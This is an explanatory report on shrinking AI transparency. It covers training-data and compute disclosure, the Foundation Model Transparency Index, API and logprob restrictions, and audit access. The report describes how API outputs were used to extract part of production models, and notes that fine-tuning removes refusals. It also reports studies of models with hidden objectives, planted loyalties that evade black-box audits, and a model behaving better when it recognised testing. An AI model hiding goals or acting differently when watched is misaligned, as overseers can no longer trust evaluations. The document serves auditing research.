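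| GPT-3 (OpenAI, May 2020) | 175 billion | Five collections, with the share of each | 3.14 × 10²³ operations |
| PaLM (Google, April 2022) | 540 billion | Six types of source, with the share of each | About 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Llama 1 (Meta, February 2023) | 65 billion | Seven named sources, with the share of each | 1.02 million chip-hours |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, March 2023) | Not disclosed | Public and licensed data, no names or shares | Not disclosed |
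| PaLM 2 (Google, May 2023) | Not disclosed | Five types of source, no shares | Not disclosed |
| Llama 2 (Meta, July 2023) | 70 billion | Publicly available sources, no names or shares | 1.72 million chip-hours |

Google's PaLM paper had reported that half the training text came from social media conversations and 27% from web pages. Thirteen months later, the PaLM 2 report listed web documents, books, code, mathematics and conversations without giving their proportions. It stated that Google was withholding the model's size and architectural details, and disclosed only that the largest PaLM 2 model was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM model but had taken more compute to train. Within a week, CNBC reported from internal documents that PaLM 2 had 340 billion parameters and had trained on 3.6 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, training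 took about 7.3 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly three times the figure for PaLM.

Meta kept publishing the size and compute of its models but stopped naming its data sources. The Llama 1 paper had named Books3, a collection of about 200,000 books assembled from a pirate website. In July 2023 the comedian Sarah Silverman and two other authors sued Meta for copyright infringement, and their complaint relied on that passage. The Llama 2 paper, which Meta published later that month, didn't name its data sources. Meta had probably written most of it before the lawsuit, so the timing doesn't prove that fear of litigation caused the change. But the case showed developers that publishing a list of sources could expose them to lawsuits. Meta may have withheld its sources because of that risk or because rivals could have learned from them.

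### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

A company can also withhold methods by preventing its researchers from publishing them. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former research staff, that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had made it harder for its scientists to publish. An extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describes stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now", referring to the 2017 work that Google made freely available and OpenAI used to build its GPT models.

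A six-month embargo is a limited form of secrecy, because Google would lose any trade secret in a paper on publication. But in a fast-moving field, a six-month head start may be most of what the secret was worth. The other reported restriction is harder to defend on commercial grounds. Three former researchers said that DeepMind was also very reluctant to share papers that made Gemini, Google's own model, look worse than its competitors. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A study of Gemini's faults might help rivals, but it would also inform Gemini's customers. Wexler feared a similar use of the trade secret privilege, with companies invoking it to protect information that was merely embarrassing.

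DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the field. The evidence against it comes from anonymous current and former staff, but seven is a fair number of sources for a report of this kind, and the changes they described are consistent with how little Google had disclosed about PaLM 2.

Secrecy may have made it harder for DeepMind to keep its researchers, as Sutskever's 2016 email would suggest. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported an analysis by the data company Zeki, which found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left. By the third quarter of 2026, it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers thought the publication rules might have contributed, but current and former staff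 also mentioned large pay offers, low morale and the attraction of shares in companies about to go public. Of those who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which is known for disclosing how it trains its models. Most of them were therefore probably not looking for freedom to publish. They also took what they remembered of DeepMind's methods with them, which publication rules do not prevent.

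### How the transparency index works

The broadest evidence on disclosure comes from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities began in October 2023. A foundation model is a large, general model, such as GPT-4, that can serve as the basis for many products. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies, each on the flagship model it had in May 2025. They asked 100 yes-or-no questions, which they call indicators, and gave one point for each satisfactory disclosure:

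- 34 upstream indicators cover what went into the model, including its data, compute, training methods and cost. One asks for the five largest sources of licensed data, and another for the compute used in the final training run.
- 30 model indicators cover the model itself, such as its size, its architecture, its abilities and risks, and how the company released it.
- 36 downstream indicators cover what happens afterwards, for instance how many people use the model, what the company forbids them to do with it, and whether users can see its reasoning traces.

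The index measures public disclosure, so a company can earn a point by disclosing an unflattering fact. It can sometimes earn a point without disclosing the fact at all. A company that trains on rented computers may not know how much energy they used, so it gets the point if it says so and names the supplier that does know. If a contract forbids disclosure, Wan and colleagues generally award the point as long as the company is clear about the obligation. This seems fair to the company, but a high score doesn't always mean the underlying information is public.

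The researchers have changed how they gather evidence with each edition. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2024), they instead asked companies to write their own reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. In 2025 they asked for reports again, but only seven of the 13 companies they scored provided one. For the other six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers searched company websites, papers and regulatory filings, and also had an AI agent search the companies' sites. They checked everything the agent found before using it.

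Two researchers then score every indicator independently. In 2025 they agreed on 89.4% of 1,300 decisions and settled the other 138 by discussion. The team sends every company, including those that did not write a report, its provisional scores and the reasons for them. A company has a week to give its first response and may then argue its case by email and in meetings. It can correct a mistake, point to a document the researchers missed, or disclose something new. In 2025, companies clarified or updated an average of 18.9 indicators at this stage, and their scores rose by an average of 9.7 points.

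### The scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025. IBM came first in 2025 with 95 points, the highest score in the index's history. The image-generator company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI came last with 14 each. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta fell from 60 to 31, Mistral from 55 to 18 and OpenAI from 49 to 35.

Training data and compute were among the most opaque topics. Companies earned only 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their data, such as its size and languages, 31% for explaining how they acquired it, and 26% for compute. Midjourney and Mistral scored nothing on any of the 34 upstream indicators, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI scored three points or fewer. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, even though the press had reported many licensing deals. Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key facts about the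 environmental impact of training. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used to advertise its model, a problem OpenAI had at least partly addressed for GPT-4.

Some companies withheld facts that they had previously disclosed. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs reported that it had trained its model with 6.00 × 10²³ operations, on 1.2 trillion tokens, using between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. In 2025 it gave none of these figures and wrote that its computing suppliers had sustainability programmes. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025.

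The companies disclosed less about their newer models, but they did not retract what they had already published. AI21 Labs had given its 2024 figures for Jurassic-2, and the 2025 edition assessed a newer model, Jamba 1.6. OpenAI's flagship had changed from GPT-4 to o3. A lost point can also exaggerate the decline in disclosure. In 2024 Meta received credit for disclosing that it had used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips. In 2025 it gave the type of chip and a total of 7.38 million chip-hours, but not the number of chips, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial step backwards. The 2025 figure is more useful for estimating training compute, because the number of chips helps little without knowing how long they ran.

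### How large the decline was

The average score fell from 58 to 41, but the two averages cover different companies. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists nine companies scored in both years, and their individual scores allow a fairer comparison.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change from 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Not scored | 64 | 95 | +31 |
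| Writer | Not scored | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | Not scored | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average of the nine | | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |

The average for these nine companies fell by 6.1 points, while the overall average fell by 17. Adding Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged 21.5, accounted for about 8.5 points of the overall fall. Another 2.6 points came from losing five developers that had averaged about 63 in 2024. These included the group behind the StarCoder model, which had come first with 85, and the start-up Adept, which had come last with 33.

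Even the smaller figure mixes two ways of gathering evidence, because Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but the researchers wrote them in 2025. The remaining seven companies wrote their own both times, and their average fell only from 56.0 to 54.1. Large gains at IBM and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, kept that average from falling further. The other five all scored lower, as did Anthropic and Mistral. The companies that declined include all the best-known developers in the table, but the drops at Amazon, Anthropic and Google were much smaller than the headline figure suggests.

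The questions also changed in 2025, when the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators, adapted 36 and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. A company could previously earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, however general, but now had to list the abilities it had deliberately trained for. A few became easier because companies were asked for only their five largest data sources rather than all of them. On balance the changes probably lowered scores, so a company could have lost several points without becoming more secretive. But the changes can hardly explain why Meta lost 29 points while IBM gained 31 on the same questions. Mistral's score also fell because its flagship model was open-weight in 2024 but not in 2025.

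The earlier rise in the average score, 21 points between 2023 and 2024, also needs a correction. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that information companies disclosed during scoring was worth 14.2 points in 2024. Some of it was substantial. Six companies disclosed new information about how much compute they had used, and the average compute score rose from 17% to 51%. Other disclosures only confirmed that a company had not hired outside workers to label data. OpenAI's only new disclosure was about detecting AI-generated text and images. Researchers have good reason to keep asking companies directly, but the 2024 scores are a poor baseline for measuring a trend because they partly measured how companies responded to those requests.

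The six companies that took part in all three editions of the index averaged 35.8 in 2023 and 43.0 in 2025, after a peak of 53.8 in 2024, though the 2023 and 2025 questions differ. Meta and OpenAI, the two most transparent of the six in 2023, were the two least transparent in 2025. The index is therefore weak evidence that the whole industry disclosed less in 2025 than in 2023, but much stronger evidence that some of its most influential companies did. It began seven months after the GPT-4 report, so it doesn't cover the earlier change visible in the papers on GPT-3, PaLM and their successors.

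### Secrecy or lack of effort

A missing point shows that a company did not disclose something, but not why. The company may have decided to keep the information secret, or it may not have wanted to spend weeks answering 100 questions. Wan and colleagues think effort matters considerably. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. One company that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third thought this kind of transparency inappropriate for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers also sell to businesses.

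The gap between 54 and 25 exaggerates the effect of writing a report, because companies willing to write one are probably more open anyway. Wan and colleagues tested this with six indicators that a report should not affect, because they depend on something already public, such as the terms of use or downloadable weights. Companies that wrote reports still averaged 4.6 points out of six, compared with 3.5 for the others. DeepSeek wrote no report but earned 44% of the points for compute, the third-highest share, because its published documents covered matters such as its hardware and the length of the training run.

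Most of the missing information about data and compute seems to have been unpublished rather than overlooked. For the six companies without their own reports, the AI agent found information that the human researchers had missed on an average of 8.7 downstream indicators per company, but only 0.5 upstream indicators. People overlook some facts about user policies because they are scattered across many web pages.

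Several companies have also cited commercial secrecy. Anthropic used the same sentence for 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and that it was withholding it to protect its competitive advantages and intellectual property. Those indicators accounted for half of the 54 points it missed. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing the information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30.

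Google gave more specific reasons for not disclosing information. For compute and architecture, it cited trade secrets and the risk of reverse engineering. It argued that the total number of operations, combined with the number of parameters and a summary of the data, could show competitors its approach and help attackers work out further details. It cited confidential business information for the cost of its model. For training data, it cited the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. It also said that the industry had no standard method of reporting environmental impact.

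The argument about competitors is sound up to a point. A rival who knew the compute and the number of parameters could use the rule of thumb to calculate the number of training tokens, and so learn how Google divides its budget between a larger model and more data. But Google could avoid most of this by publishing the compute and withholding the number of parameters. It also didn't explain how knowing the total number of operations would help someone attack the model. The poisoning argument gives a company some reason not to list the exact websites it collects from, but much less reason to withhold the number of tokens or the proportion in English.

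OpenAI is the clearest case in which lack of effort cannot be the main explanation. It wrote its own report and took part in the exchange over its scores, yet earned no more than three of the 34 upstream points. Its developers know how much compute they used. But not every omission at OpenAI looks like a trade secret. Its reliance on Microsoft's data centres was common knowledge, and information that competitors already have does not legally qualify as a trade secret, although competitors may not have known which provider OpenAI used to train o3. The scores for Midjourney, Mistral and xAI could reflect secrecy, indifference or both.

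Companies probably also withhold information about their training data because of copyright. Wan and colleagues point out that lawsuits discourage companies from describing what they trained on, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case brought by writers. A list of sources may well be commercially valuable, but a company facing such claims would have reason to hide it even if it were worthless to competitors. Neither the index nor a company's own account is enough to separate these motives.

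### What IBM's score proves

IBM earned all 34 upstream points. It named its data sources, released its training code and published its costs. The 8-billion-parameter Granite model cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final run of the main training stage. IBM's example shows that a company can disclose this information and stay in business. Wan and colleagues infer from the wide range of scores that disclosure depends mainly on each company's choices rather than on industry-wide pressures.

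IBM probably had much less to lose from that choice than OpenAI or Google would. When asked in April 2023 whether GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had cost more. IBM's model did not compete with the most capable systems, so other developers had little to gain from its recipe. IBM also sells to businesses that worry about pirated data and biased outputs, and it advertises its openness to them. Consumers are less likely to ask where the training data came from. The pattern across companies fits this explanation, since developers disclosed the least about compute for the models that, according to estimates by the research organisation Epoch AI, probably used the most.

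IBM's score of 95 has other limits. Almost all its answers followed the format of the researchers' examples, which suggests that the company prepared carefully for the test. That is legitimate, but it means the score partly measures diligence. The index also gives every question equal weight, so a company gains as much from publishing an organisation chart as from naming its licensed data. Two Stanford institutes that house the index have partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and state that it did not affect the scores, and the company reports are public for readers who doubt them.

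There seems to be no 2026 edition of the index yet. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2026) published their paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but it covers the 2025 edition. The latest scores therefore describe models such as Claude 4 and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. The scores also predate August 2026, when penalties began under the European Union's AI Act. The Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores in the next edition.

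## How access to weights and activations narrowed, 2020 to 2026

The transparency index scores what companies publish about their models, but companies also decide how closely outsiders may examine the models themselves. From November 2019, anyone could download the full GPT-2 and inspect its weights. Seven months later, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own servers and let approved customers send it text over the internet. Researchers can now study the weights of many open-weight models, but the interfaces to some leading closed models return even less information about their internal workings than GPT-3's did.

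### GPT-3 and structured access

OpenAI (2020) offered GPT-3 through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send inputs to a model and receive its outputs. The company gave three reasons for not releasing the model's weights for download. Selling access would help pay for its research. Few smaller organisations could have afforded to run such a large model. And OpenAI could cut off customers who misused the model through the API, which it could not do once they had downloaded the weights.

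Revenue and the risk of misuse explain why OpenAI didn't publish GPT-3's weights. The cost of running the model is a good argument for offering an API, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI withheld the weights. In September 2020 OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products, and the licence would have been worth much less if Microsoft's competitors could have downloaded the model for free. Academics could also apply for API access, but by then OpenAI had tens of thousands of applicants and was starting with a very limited number of researchers, giving priority to work on fairness and representation.

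*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) defended controlled access to models, such as through an API, as a general policy. Shevlane argued that a model is both information, which people can copy, and a tool, which they can use without holding a copy. A developer that controls only the information must choose between making the model unusable and leaving its use unrestricted. For example, Microsoft researchers released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. The chatbot was useless without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it however they liked. With an API, a developer can vet its customers, forbid certain uses, watch for violations and change the rules later.

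Shevlane was mainly worried about misuse and thought blanket secrecy would usually be unnecessary. He wanted developers to let outside researchers study a model's internals through the interface. For example, a researcher could upload an interpretability tool, and the developer would run it on the model and send back the results. The developer could also give deeper access to trusted researchers who agreed not to share anything that would help someone rebuild the model. He left open how much detail would reveal too much, such as whether researchers could examine single neurons or only the activations of whole layers.

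He also expected critics to object that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in their own decisions. He answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, including a minimum level of access for interpretability research. Without such rules, developers have good reason to build the parts of the interface that customers pay for and neglect the parts meant for researchers, and they have broadly done so.

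### How outputs reveal part of a model

Structured access works only if customers can use a model without learning how to reproduce it. In March 2024, two research teams independently showed that the outputs of several commercial models revealed part of their design.

The leak comes from the last step of a language model's computation. By that point the model has condensed everything it has worked out about the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the final hidden vector, h. It then gives every token in its vocabulary a score for how well that token would come next, by multiplying h by a fixed table of weights, W:

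scores = W × h

A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its hidden vector has numbers. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) gives the example of a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a hidden vector of 4,096 numbers. The model produces 100,000 scores at each step, but they all depend on those 4,096 numbers.

A toy model with five words and a d of 2 shows why this matters. It reads three different texts, A, B and C:

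| Word | Weights in W | Scores for A, h = (3, 1) | Scores for B, h = (1, 2) | Scores for C, h = (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| dog | (0, 1) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| fish | (1, 1) | 4 | 3 | 10 |
| bird | (2, 1) | 7 | 4 | 15 |
| horse | (1, −1) | 2 | −1 | 0 |

To score "bird" after text A, the model calculates 2 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 7. A customer can see only the scores, not the weights or the hidden vectors, but she can notice that each word's score for C equals its score for A plus twice its score for B. That would rarely hold for all five words if the scores were unrelated. For every further text she tries, the list of scores will be a weighted sum of the first two lists, so she can conclude that d is 2.

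She also learns that W always makes the score for "fish" equal the sum of the scores for "cat" and "dog", so she can predict it without asking. But she can't recover the exact weights, because a model with every weight in W doubled and every hidden number halved would produce exactly the same scores.

The same reasoning works on a real model, but she would need thousands of lists before a new one was a mixture of the others. Because computers round their numbers, the match wouldn't be exact, so she would look for a sharp drop in how much each new list adds. Finlayson and colleagues proved that the pattern is still visible when an interface returns probabilities instead of raw scores, as most do.

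### What the two teams recovered

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, first tested the idea on six open-weight models, where they could look up the answer. They got the hidden dimension, d, right to within one for five of them. For the sixth, the smallest GPT-2, they got 757 rather than the published 768, and found that the model used only 757 dimensions.

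They then tried five of OpenAI's commercial models, with the company's permission. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but it let customers raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose. The team combined these two features to work out the missing scores. OpenAI confirmed that every value of d they recovered was correct.

| OpenAI model | Value of d | Cost of finding d | Cost of recovering W |
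|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

For ada and babbage, the team recovered all of W except for the ambiguity described in the toy example, with a typical error of less than 0.001 per weight. They then deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish d for the two GPT-3.5 models, which were still in commercial use. Finlayson and colleagues had no such agreement, and the same month they published their own estimate of d for gpt-3.5-turbo, about 4,096.

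Nine of the 14 people on Carlini's team worked at Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A competitor could have learned something about the model's size from d, which measures the model's width and often correlates with its total number of parameters. OpenAI had stopped publishing parameter counts a year earlier. But W is a small part of a model. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, for example, d is 4,096 and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so W contains about 131 million weights, or roughly 2% of the total. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to earlier layers, and no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered.

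The finding matters more for what counts as a trade secret. American trade secret law does not protect information that others can readily learn by proper means, and any customer could have found the width of a GPT-3.5 model for a few hundred dollars. OpenAI could reply that its terms of use forbid reverse engineering. A court would then have to decide whether breaking those terms counts as improper means.

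### What interfaces return now

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their APIs. The team had suggested several defences, most of which would make the APIs less useful to ordinary customers. A provider could stop customers from adjusting scores, add random noise to the probabilities, or refuse to combine the two features in one request. It could also add meaningless dimensions to W to make the model look wider than it was.

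In the OpenAI forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user described a change that took effect on 3 March 2024. Customers could still adjust a token's score to make the model choose it more or less often, but the adjustment no longer affected the probabilities they received. This fairly narrow fix removed the leak and kept both features.

Access to token probabilities later shrank much further. OpenAI's reasoning models generally don't provide these probabilities. In early 2026, developers in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* tested several models with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.1 returned probabilities for the five most likely tokens, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned only one and gave a server error if asked for more, although one developer later got 20 from GPT-5.4. Late in 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* said developers could request probabilities only with reasoning switched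 off. GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model in the guide, doesn't let customers switch reasoning off, so they can't get probabilities from it.

Google seems to have made a similar change. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, the user J_Kvt asked why logprobs worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models. A respondent said that the newer models were working as intended and that version 3 models no longer returned probabilities.

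Neither OpenAI's guide nor the reply on Google's forum gives a reason. Protecting W can't be the whole explanation, because narrower fixes were available. Finlayson and colleagues mention that full lists of probabilities are useful for distillation, which gives a company a commercial reason to withhold them. Probabilities can also expose details of the input that are unrelated to the user's question. *What do your logits know?* (2026) found that a classifier given only a model's 20 highest scores could predict such details better than chance. Probabilities may also be less useful, or harder to provide, for a model that reasons at length before it answers.

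When researchers lost access to output probabilities, they needed many more queries to measure a model's behavior precisely. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether changing an applicant's name alters the chance that a model answers "yes". If she can see the probabilities, she needs one query for each name. Otherwise she has to repeat the question and count the answers, and measuring a chance near 50% to within one percentage point takes about 10,000 repetitions for each name.

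Finlayson and colleagues describe another loss, a way for customers to check which model a provider was running or detect an unannounced update. The set of scores a model can produce works as a signature, because even a small change to the weights alters it. Finlayson and colleagues therefore suggested that companies keep the leak and treat it as a feature. A company that had just learned that strangers could measure its model was unlikely to agree, because the scores that let customers check on it also revealed information it wanted to keep secret.

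### Whether auditors need the internals

Losing access to internals matters most if auditors need that access to find serious faults. Casper and colleagues make the best-known case that auditors do need it, mainly by surveying earlier experiments. Three of these researchers worked at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for developers and would benefit from deeper access.

Their basic argument is that a limited number of tests can easily miss a rare fault. If a fault appears in a proportion p of conversations, the chance that n random tests all miss it is:

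(1 − p)ⁿ

Ten thousand random tests have a 99% chance of missing a fault that appears once in a million conversations. A popular chatbot may have a hundred million conversations in a day, and about a hundred of them would go wrong. Good auditors choose their tests more deliberately, but with black-box access they have to guess where to look.

With white-box access, they can search more efficiently by using gradients to adjust an input little by little until the model fails. This works much better than blind search for models that process images. It is harder for text, because words can't be changed gradually, and Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most effective attacks on language models were prompts that people wrote by hand. But gradient methods find strings of apparent gibberish that no person would think of trying.

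Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but several experiments have found that retraining a model on a small number of examples can almost completely undo this. An auditor who can retrain a model can therefore find out what someone who stole the weights could make it do. With black-box access, she may see only the refusals, and she can't tell whether they come from the model or from a separate filter the company put in front of it.

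The more direct test is to hide a fault in a model and see who finds it. In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective of exploiting errors in the system that scored its answers, then challenged four teams to work out what was wrong. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This is good evidence that deeper access helps, but because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, it doesn't show how much each contributed.

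Later experiments gave more mixed results. *AuditBench* (2026) had an AI agent investigate models with hidden behaviours, such as flattery or self-promotion, that the models had learned not to admit. The agent did best with black-box tools that helped it question the model. Tools that used activations raised its success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one group of models but made almost no difference on another. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an AI auditor looked for biases that researchers had planted in models for clinical use. All three white-box tools helped it find racial bias, but one of them, which alters activations, worsened its results for age bias.

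These results are evidence against the assumption that more access always produces a better audit. The auditors were AI agents rather than experienced researchers, and they may have used the tools badly. In the clinical experiment, using a white-box tool also used up two of the auditor's turns. But human auditors have limited time too, and a misleading measurement can misdirect them.

Black-box methods also have clear failures. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) reports that five of them detected a model's planted loyalty to a particular party only when the auditors knew whom it served. Knowing what activated the loyalty was not enough. These tests were all black-box, so they don't prove that white-box methods would have worked.

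Cen and Alur regard black-box access as the minimum for any audit and offer a sensible way to decide when an auditor needs more. They treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts with a presumption, such as that a hiring tool treats men and women equally, and decides in advance how strong the evidence must be to overturn it and how often she is willing to be wrong. She can then calculate what evidence she needs and whether querying the model will provide it. A few thousand queries may well be enough for the hiring tool. If the claim is that a model has no hidden loyalty, she may not be able to test it with any realistic number of queries, which would give her grounds to demand access to the internals.

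Cen and Alur also think that full access is often unnecessary, because regulators can't tailor an audit to the details of every system. But they give probabilities as an example of the extra information auditors often need. This means companies have been withdrawing some of the access that even a fairly moderate proposal relied on.

Google has argued for a much lower limit on access. In 2021 lobbying on the European Union's draft AI Act, quoted by Casper and colleagues, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. *AuditBench* gives that claim some support for certain faults, but "always" goes well beyond the evidence. An auditor with white-box access can use every black-box method, plus others that black-box access doesn't allow, and can ignore any that don't help.

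### Interpretability inside the companies

Activations matter most to researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it. As companies closed their leading models, their own staff could still study the most capable ones, while almost everyone else in the field worked on open-weight models.

Anthropic published one of the best-known studies of a closed model, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in May 2024. Its researchers wanted to know what the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet represented. A single number in a model's activations usually plays a part in many unrelated ideas, so they trained a second, simpler network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the ideas. It rewrites each list of activations, x, as a combination of features, of which only a few are active at a time, and then tries to rebuild the original list from them. In simplified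 form, training minimises:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total strength of the active features)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list, so the first term penalises differences between it and the original. The second term penalises using too many features, and λ sets the balance between the two. Researchers hope these penalties will result in each feature having one recognisable meaning.

The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, many of which had clear meanings. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. When the researchers fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. Other features responded to errors in computer code, excessive praise and deception, all of which would interest a safety auditor.

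Anthropic did not state the size of Claude 3 Sonnet and left the units off some charts, explaining that the model was proprietary for both safety and competitive reasons. It also did not release the weights, the activations or the trained autoencoders. Readers could browse examples of what activated a feature, and the public could briefly talk to a version of Claude that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. But outsiders couldn't test a feature on their own text, look for lies that failed to activate the deception feature, or train another autoencoder to see whether it found the same features.

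OpenAI made much the same choice the following month. It found 16 million features in GPT-4 but released autoencoders only for GPT-2, which was already public. Security is a legitimate reason for caution, because someone who knows which features are involved in refusing a request might be able to suppress them. This concern applies much more to the autoencoders than to parameter counts or the units on a chart.

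The companies deserve credit for publishing work that nobody had a right to see, and they described their methods in enough detail for others to use on their own models. But outsiders can't check the claims about Claude and GPT-4, including how often an explanation fails. An independent researcher would most want to check that failure rate, because a company will naturally pick clear examples for its papers.

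### Shared tools for open-weight models

Researchers outside the leading companies now have good tools for studying models they can download, and some of the best come from those same companies. In July 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. The project used about 15% as much computing as training the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, far more than most university groups could afford. A second version in December 2025 covered the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

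In March 2025 Anthropic described a way of tracing how a model's features influence one another as it produces an answer, and used it on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated features for Texas and then used them to reach Austin. Two months later Anthropic and its partners released a library that lets anyone do this kind of tracing. The library initially supported a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion, but not Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose weights Anthropic had not released.

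Larger open-weight models need expensive hardware, and the National Deep Inference Fabric partly solves that problem. The US National Science Foundation funds it, and David Bau of Northeastern University, one of Casper's co-authors, leads it. Researchers write an experiment on their own computers and send it to a shared server, which runs it on the model and returns the requested activations. This setup closely resembles the central hub for many developers' models that Shevlane proposed in 2022. But the Fabric hosts models whose weights are already public, so it has never had to stop users from copying them. A developer of a closed model would need an additional safeguard to stop users from reconstructing its weights from what the server returned.

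The methods used to study open-weight models seem to carry over fairly well to closed ones. Anthropic developed its autoencoders on a model with a single layer before using them on Claude 3 Sonnet. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers applied techniques from small models to Chinchilla, an unreleased model with 70 billion parameters, to see how it answered multiple-choice questions. They located the components that selected the letter of the answer, but their explanation of what those components did held up only partly when they replaced the usual letters with random ones.

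Specific results carry over less reliably from open-weight models to closed ones. Casper and colleagues note that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 used text generated by running a gradient method on open-weight models. In the original 2023 experiments, however, these attacks worked about half the time on GPT-4 and only about 2% of the time on Claude 2. Outsiders can therefore use an open-weight model to form a hypothesis about a closed one, but they must still test it on the closed model. They also can't judge how similar the two models are, because the companies no longer publish the size or training details of their best models.

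### Who outside can see activations

In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested, and it may have behaved well for that reason. Anthropic's researchers found activations associated with this recognition and suppressed them. In some of the tests, the model then misbehaved more often. An outside evaluator with black-box access could have recorded the good behaviour and perhaps suspected the cause, but could not have suppressed the activations to check.

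Outside evaluators seldom get to record or alter the activations of leading closed models. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that evaluators often have only black-box access, though they can sometimes also read the model's reasoning. They may have days rather than weeks to do the work, and often can't verify what the company tells them about the model. Brundage and colleagues likewise describe black-box access as typical of current outside evaluations. Public reports leave it unclear whether any outside body recorded or altered the activations of a leading closed model in 2025 or 2026.

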